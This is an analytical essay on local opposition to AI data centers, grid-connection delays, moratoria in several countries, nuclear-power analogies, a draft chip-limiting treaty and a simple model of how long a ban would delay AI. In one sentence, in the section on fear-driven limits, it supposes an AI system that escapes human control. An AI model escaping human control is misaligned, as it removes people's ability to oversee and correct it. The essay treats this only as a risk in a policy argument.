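The best test would resemble the experiment in which Abdulla and colleagues hid the names of power sources. Researchers would describe a proposed building to residents, randomly calling it a warehouse, a data center or an AI data center. They would also vary its size, noise, water use, number of jobs and effect on electricity bills. Any difference in opposition between otherwise identical data centers with and without the AI label would measure the effect of AI itself. With opposition near 70 percent, the survey would need about 1,400 people per version to have a good chance of detecting a five-point difference.

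Surveys can't show whether opposition stops projects, so researchers would also need planning records. They could follow applications in the same counties for AI data centers, other data centers, warehouses and factories, and compare how many won approval, how long approval took and how many ended in court. They would need to match the projects by land area and power demand. If AI projects did worse than other data centers of the same size, that would suggest targeted dread. If all 300-megawatt projects did badly, general opposition and a strained grid would be better explanations.

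Developers often keep their customers secret and don't reveal whether a building will train AI models, which complicates such a study. But researchers could also use this secrecy by checking whether opposition grew when residents learned that the customer was an AI company, although residents usually learn other unwelcome details at the same time.

### Waiting for electricity

A determined company can put up a data center building quickly. In 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, turned a disused factory in Memphis, Tennessee, into one of the world's largest AI data centers in 122 days. So the country can still build some large things quickly, at least when a private owner is in a hurry and can use standard equipment. Getting electricity to the building often takes longer. In 2024 Dominion, Virginia's main electric utility, told developers that the largest new data centers might wait up to seven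 years for a connection.

The delay occurs partly because a big data center may need new substations, power plants and long-distance lines, and the lines need the state and local approvals that already slow transmission. Equipment is also scarce. Data centers face the same long waits for transformers as new power lines do. Three companies make most of the world's large gas turbines, and some customers who ordered one in 2025 faced waits of five years or more.

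Speculative requests inflate the queue for grid connections. Texas's grid operator had requests for 474 gigawatts of new connections, about 90 percent of it for data centers, when Abbott ordered the audit, according to Foley & Lardner's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections And Calls For Verification* (2026). That is more than five times the state's peak demand in 2023. A developer can request power in several places and build in only one, so much of the requested demand will never exist. The grid operator had planned to audit several proposals before Abbott intervened, as Cobler notes in *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals* (2026). If the audit removes speculative requests, the remaining projects could be connected sooner.

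The research firm BloombergNEF estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 gigawatts of data centers and cost their developers up to $15 billion, or about $300 million per gigawatt, according to Patel (2026), in *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*. The Port Washington campus would cost about $4.3 billion per gigawatt, based on the $15 billion and 3.5 gigawatts that Ballotpedia reports, so such a delay would add up to about 7 percent to the cost of a similar campus. Developers may care more about losing time to competitors. By mid-November, Texas's environmental regulators were reviewing data center permits again, according to Rains (2026), in *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

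Some companies avoid the queue by generating their own electricity. In Memphis, xAI brought in dozens of portable gas turbines because the local utility couldn't supply enough power in time. Neighbors complained about the pollution, and civil rights and environmental groups threatened to sue over turbines that had started without air permits. In July 2025 the county health department gave xAI permits for 15 of them. Generating power on site avoids the delay at the utility but makes a data center noisier and dirtier, which gives residents another reason to object. Turbines are also in short supply. In New York, on-site power may not help at all, since Hochul's order pauses environmental permits and a large gas plant needs one for its emissions.

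### Limits in other countries

Ireland, the Netherlands and Singapore all restricted data centers because of electricity and land, before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made AI a subject of everyday conversation. These cases show that a country can halt data centers without widespread fear of AI.

Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019, when existing ones used about 7 percent of its electricity, and lifted the pause in 2022. The next year it held a competition that favored efficient designs and allowed four operators to build about 80 megawatts in total. Meanwhile, many developers built across the strait in Johor, Malaysia, where land was cheaper and power easier to get.

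In Ireland, data centers used 22 percent of metered electricity in 2024, up from 5 percent in 2015. The grid operator had largely stopped accepting new ones around Dublin by 2022 and expected that to last until 2028. In December 2025 the energy regulator allowed new connections again, on condition that new data centers provide generation or storage to match their own demand. Irish officials treated the problem as a lack of grid capacity, and the rule makes much more sense as a response to that than to fear of AI.

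Amsterdam and a neighboring municipality paused new data centers for a year in 2019, mainly because they took up scarce land and grid capacity. Meta later planned a data center on 166 hectares of farmland at Zeewolde, east of the city, and the dispute over it looked more like an American one. A local party that opposed the plan won the most votes in the March 2022 council election, and Meta later dropped it. The national government also restricted the largest data centers to a few areas.

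China and the United Arab Emirates have fewer obstacles of this kind. China's government adopted a plan in 2022 to steer data centers toward western provinces with more land and energy, and it can build the long power lines they need. In May 2025 the Emirates and the United States announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that could eventually use 5 gigawatts. Its developers had to wait for American permission to import advanced chips, but local opposition did not noticeably delay them. Strong building capacity and weak opposition occur together in these cases, as they do for reactors in China and South Korea, so their effects can't be separated.

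### How much companies are building anyway

New York's pause covers a small part of the industry. The New York and New Jersey market had 657 megawatts of data centers in operation at the end of 2025, while Virginia had 11,275 megawatts, about 17 times as much, according to Cushman & Wakefield figures reported by Inside Climate News. The pause could still matter for future growth. By May 2026, developers had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts in New York, with more than 8 gigawatts of those requests arriving in 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). Developers may not intend to build all of it, since that would give New York more capacity than Virginia has now.

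A lasting halt in Virginia would be much more serious. Loudoun County, near Washington, has the world's densest cluster of data centers and has collected large tax revenues from them. Its board voted in September 2026 to pause new applications, according to a headline in DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. Loudoun's residents have lived beside data centers for years, so this opposition can't come only from unfamiliarity.

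Investment has continued despite the local bans. Early in 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend about $650 billion that year, mostly on data centers and chips. If disruptions totaled $68 billion every quarter, they would reach about $270 billion a year, or some 40 percent of that spending. But a disrupted project's full cost may be spread over many years of construction, and the same project can be counted again if its delay continues. Many developers will also build later or in another county. Local opposition therefore probably prevented far less than 40 percent of investment in 2026.

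## What the record implies for slowing AI

Protests, local bans and long waits for electricity have moved or delayed many data centers, but the world's supply of AI computing power is still growing fast. Both supporters and opponents of deliberately slowing AI cite the history of nuclear power.

### Arguments from nuclear history

In an AI Impacts essay, Heninger argues that ordinary laws and agencies can stop one frightening technology for decades while the rest of society carries on. The essay starts with nuclear power and then gives other examples. No law explicitly forbids geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate), yet scientists and activists have prevented even research on it. Regulators have nearly eliminated vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. No country openly has a biological weapons program, although the Soviet Union kept developing the weapons after signing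 the treaties.

Heninger also doubts that a banned industry simply moves abroad. Most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, and such clusters are hard to rebuild elsewhere. Countries that build reactors today still use types that engineers developed before 1970. This is decent evidence that strict rules in one country can slow invention everywhere, but reactor construction did move abroad, mostly to China. AI companies might keep improving their systems for years with known methods and more chips, so a country that copies well could make a lot of progress without inventing much.

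In *We've seen the data center hysterics before* (Washington Examiner, 2026), former Trump White House official Alex Pfeiffer argues that Americans let protesters stop reactor construction "temporarily" and lost the ability to build, and that data center moratoria would do the same to AI. The country did lose that ability, but it is doubtful that protesters were what stopped construction. Reactor orders collapsed in 1975, mainly because electricity demand slowed, so suppliers would have lost most of their work even without protests.

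Ulrik Horn doubts the analogy because nuclear power depends more on accumulated skills than AI does. A country that stops building reactors loses its welders, suppliers and experienced managers, and repealing the rules doesn't bring them back. If AI companies could resume work soon after a halt, the halt would do less lasting damage than Pfeiffer fears and be easier to reverse than Heninger's examples suggest. Chipmaking is an exception because it takes at least as much accumulated skill as reactor building.

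Nora Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) makes a different objection, that governments could not enforce a lasting halt without creating a worse danger. Belrose thinks a government powerful enough to enforce a worldwide pause would bring a serious risk of permanent tyranny. Each country would gain by staying out of an agreement, so any realistic pause would be national. Researchers would move abroad or work remotely for foreign labs, and safety researchers at home would have only older models to study. Chips would also keep improving. If computing power per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, it grows 16-fold in ten years, and lifting the pause could cause a sudden jump in what AI can do.

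Matthew Barnett likewise expects that an indefinite pause would eventually need a worldwide police state, because the cost of training a powerful system keeps falling. Heninger disagrees, but says Barnett accepts that a regulatory ratchet within existing institutions might hold AI back for 50 years, though not for 1,000. Most of Heninger's examples have lasted about 50 years. Heninger also doubts that a police state would survive for 1,000 years, since any institution has to persuade each new generation to keep it.

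Nuclear history doesn't show how long such rules would work for AI. Power reactors have always needed purpose-built sites, so nuclear regulators never had to deal with a technology that got cheaper and smaller every year.

### If fear stalled nuclear power

If fear of nuclear power in particular stopped the reactors, a democracy can deliberately limit a technology that its companies know how to build. Austria and Germany did this without becoming police states, and the owners of finished plants complied.

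Supporters of limits on AI might have to wait for an accident, though. Italy, Germany and China all acted after nuclear accidents. Austria voted before Three Mile Island, but its vote was close enough for party politics to decide. Nobody can plan for an accident, and the rules that follow one may address whatever just failed instead of the greatest danger.

A limit adopted out of fear would probably also be national. Austria, Italy and Germany gave up nuclear power while France kept its reactors. A country that closes its reactors at least removes the ones nearest its people. Stopping advanced AI training at home would protect them much less from a system that escapes human control, because one trained abroad could do the same harm.

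The limit might also outlast the reasons for it. In 2011 Germany suspended its oldest reactors, initially for three months, and none of them ran again. Austria kept its ban even after public opinion moved back in favor of the plant. A pause on AI that lasts until developers prove their systems safe could continue indefinitely, because nobody knows how to prove that. Anyone who thinks advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic will see that as an advantage.

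### If weak building capacity stalled it

If reactors stalled for the same reasons as subways, AI might slow down without anyone deciding that it should. AI companies would wait years for power lines and transformers, and so would everyone else who needs a data center. AI made up only about a quarter of data center work in 2025, according to *Pausing isn't policy*, an Asterisk article by Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge. The rest includes shopping, banking and hospital records.

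A shortage might hurt hospitals more than AI labs. The leading labs don't use most of the world's AI computing power, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, by the research group Epoch AI. Much of it goes to other work, such as biology, robotics and recommendation systems. Labs with rich investors could outbid those users for scarce capacity, so training of the most advanced systems might slow less than construction.

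A slowdown caused by weak building capacity would have little effect on countries that build well. China can build power lines quickly, and the United Arab Emirates has had little local opposition to its AI campus. The slowdown would also end if a government fixed its permitting. People who relied on weak building capacity to slow AI would also have to oppose new power lines for homes and factories.

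If the nuclear industry failed because its projects ran late and over budget, its record is also poor evidence of whether voters can stop an industry that is building quickly and making its owners rich.

The two causes may have multiplied each other, as in the earlier example with 20 veto points. If so, fear of AI would delay construction most in countries with many veto points, such as the United States. The United States has received 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022, and China about 10 percent, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. American procedures therefore matter more for AI than they did for nuclear power, which other countries could expand without building in the United States.

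### Stopping the buildings

A data center moratorium usually works through existing local veto points, such as zoning boards and state environmental permits. Residents can use these whether they worry about human extinction or about noise.

The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would add a national halt. Under the U.S. Senate text, the Energy Secretary could subpoena records and inspect sites to check compliance. The conditions for lifting the halt include union jobs and an end to data center subsidies, and Congress would also have to expressly end the halt. The bill would also restrict compute by banning exports of chips and other computing hardware.

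Sanders argues for a pause mainly to gain time. In his office's announcement, he said Congress was "way behind" in understanding the AI revolution. A reader commenting on Purser's article argued that such a bill could unite people worried about AI safety with people worried about jobs and the environment. American opponents of nuclear power built a similar coalition with environmentalists and campaigners against nuclear weapons.

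Purser calls a moratorium an attempted "double-bank shot" because it regulates buildings to limit computing power and, through that, what AI can do. Construction elsewhere in the region continued during Singapore's pause, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon have since committed billions of dollars to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. Purser also objects that the export ban would make other countries adopt American labor and environmental priorities unrelated to AI safety.

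Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) is more sympathetic. It counts at least 100 local moratoria and says they can give residents time to negotiate with developers but are unlikely to slow the national boom. Depp (2026), in *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button*, argues from a free-market position that demand continues after a ban and the facility "simply goes elsewhere". A moratorium doesn't add generators or transformers, so the grid's problems remain. From the left, Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* calls moratoria a tempting shortcut that would probably concentrate wealth further. For example, companies with existing data centers could face fewer new competitors.

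Depp is probably right about a single town or state. But relocation takes time when most places are short of power, and each new moratorium leaves developers with fewer alternatives. How much a ban slows AI depends mainly on where it applies and how much construction moves elsewhere.

### Limiting the chips

A compute restriction works through a handful of companies instead of thousands of local boards. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) explains that only three companies make the fast memory these chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest circuits.

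Governments could use this concentration in several ways. The United States has limited exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, mainly to keep a rival behind. A licensing law would require companies to get approval for any training run that uses more than a set amount of computing. A treaty could cap training everywhere.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted such a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers AI much smarter than humans an extinction risk. The United States and China would lead the agreement. Its limits depend on the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run.

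| Activity | Treatment under the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Training below 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Approval and monitoring |
| Training above 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Owning more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 in 2025) | Allowed only in monitored facilities |
| Using existing AI models | Allowed |

The upper limit is strict, at about a quarter of the computing used for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. Scher and colleagues would have countries start enforcement with diplomacy and sanctions, but would allow them to go further to disrupt a forbidden project. They accept that governments don't yet have the political will for any of this.

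A county board can stop a data center by refusing a permit, but enforcing a chip treaty requires customs officers, technically trained inspectors and intelligence agencies that keep working for decades. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission oversees fewer than 100 power reactors, all at known sites. The United States has 5,427 data centers by Stanford HAI's count, though the treaty would move AI chips into a smaller number of monitored buildings. If weak state capacity helped stall American construction, it would probably also make a compute restriction harder to enforce, but it wouldn't prevent a moratorium on new data centers.

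Large sites are fairly easy to find, but small ones are a problem. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that by September 2026 the group had used satellite images and permits to cover sites with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing power. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposed agreements and concluded that finding hidden chips would be the first task to become unworkable. Satellites reliably detect facilities above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

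More efficient algorithms make this worse. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years, close to the smallest number that satellites can reliably detect. After four years, a training run at the treaty's upper limit would be as effective as one 81 times as large today. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that regulators would have to keep adjusting any fixed threshold. It also finds that most of the tools best suited to checking a treaty still need research or are speculative.

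For this reason, Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on better algorithms. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and would check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. This part of the plan comes closest to what Belrose and Barnett fear, because monitoring researchers would require a government to police ideas, which goes beyond regulating expensive equipment such as chips or the machinery that nuclear inspectors check.

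The history of nuclear weapons is a better guide to the diplomacy of slowing AI than the history of power plants. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. One of them argues that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop others from getting the bomb. China could be just as suspicious of a chip treaty proposed by the United States, which has most of the chips. Scher and colleagues try to address this by giving both countries seats on the governing council and letting each verify compliance independently.

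### How much time a ban would buy

Suppose a region would host a share *s* of the world's planned computing capacity. A ban stops a fraction *b* of that construction, and companies move a fraction *r* of what it stopped to other places. World capacity then falls short of the plan by

*s* × *b* × (1 − *r*)

If the region would have hosted half of world capacity, the ban stops 90 percent of that half, and 40 percent of the stopped capacity is built elsewhere, then world capacity will be 27 percent lower than it would have been without the ban (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.6).

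The delay is the time growth takes to make up the shortfall. If capacity doubles every *D* months, getting from 73 percent of the plan to 100 percent takes *D* × log₂(1/0.73), or about 0.45*D*. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. If total capacity grows at the same rate, the delay is about four months.

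The table repeats the calculation for other cases. The inputs are illustrative guesses, except for the doubling time and the American share of AI computing power since 2022.

| Ban | *s* | *b* | *r* | Shortfall | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region with half of world capacity | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 27% | 4 months |
| United States | 0.72 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 39% | 6 months |
| United States, with a strict chip export ban | 0.72 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 58% | 11 months |
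| One small state | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09% | 9 hours |

The small state loses nearly all of its new data centers but delays AI worldwide by less than a day, because its share of new data centers is tiny and developers can easily build in a neighboring state instead.

Extending a ban doesn't add much to the delay. The shortfall starts small because the ban affects only new construction. After nine months, half of planned capacity would be new, so the 27 percent shortfall in new capacity would reduce the total by 13.5 percent. The total shortfall then levels off near 27 percent because the rest of the world keeps doubling its capacity. With these inputs, a ten-year ban would leave the world about four months behind.

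Relocation would not undermine a limit on chip production if the limit covered every factory. Halving the world's output would eventually cause a nine-month delay, and stopping production would halt growth. This is the strongest argument for restricting chips instead of buildings.

The relocation fraction is the least certain input. If chips are the main constraint, companies will install them wherever they can find power, so nearly all of the lost capacity will be built elsewhere. If electricity is the constraint, little will move for the first few years.

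Better algorithms also shorten the delay. If computing from chips grows 2.5-fold a year and algorithms make it three times as effective each year, effective computing grows 7.5-fold a year, doubling about every four months. The 27 percent shortfall then means a delay of less than two months. Heninger expects algorithms to improve much more slowly during a long pause, as money and talent leave the field. That slowdown is plausible in a worldwide halt, but less so when nearly three-quarters of planned capacity still gets built.

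Scher and colleagues use a different method and get a similarly short figure. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but other countries did not, it might take a couple of years for someone else to catch up. Both estimates are far shorter than the decades for which American reactor construction stopped.

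### Where the comparison breaks

A reactor in China can't supply electricity to Ohio, so a country that blocks reactors at home gives up their output. But because AI is software, a company can train a model in Malaysia and sell it to customers in Ohio the day training ends, and a thief can copy the model. Governments could ban the use of foreign models, but that would be much harder to enforce than a ban on building reactors. Heninger replies that governments can still prosecute researchers based on where they live, and that the United States applies its laws far beyond its borders.

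AI data centers also take less time to build than reactors. Many American reactors took more than ten years, while Epoch AI finds that the largest AI data centers go from empty land to operation in less than two. Opponents therefore have less time to organize, and regulators have fewer chances to change the rules during construction. Builders also owe less interest. At a 10 percent rate, interest adds about two-thirds to the cost of a ten-year project but only a tenth to that of a two-year one. Slowly accumulating rules and interest would therefore affect data centers much less than they affected reactors, so a government that wants to stop a data center has to act early and openly.

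The buyers of AI computing power are also richer and keener than the utilities, which canceled reactors in the 1970s because they no longer needed the electricity. Five technology companies owned 71 percent of AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, and they want more. American investment in AI data centers and equipment doubled to 1.4 percent of economic output by early 2026. But in June, Epoch AI projected that the biggest companies' spending would soon exceed the cash their businesses bring in. If AI earns less than lenders expect, orders could collapse as reactor orders did in 1975, and people might later credit protesters with the slowdown.

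Finally, AI chips come from far fewer suppliers than reactors did. American utilities alone could choose among four reactor vendors, and other countries had their own. No other company can yet replace TSMC or ASML. A compute restriction would therefore be easier to start than a worldwide limit on reactors would have been, but it would depend on Taiwan and the Netherlands, whose governments could refuse to take part.
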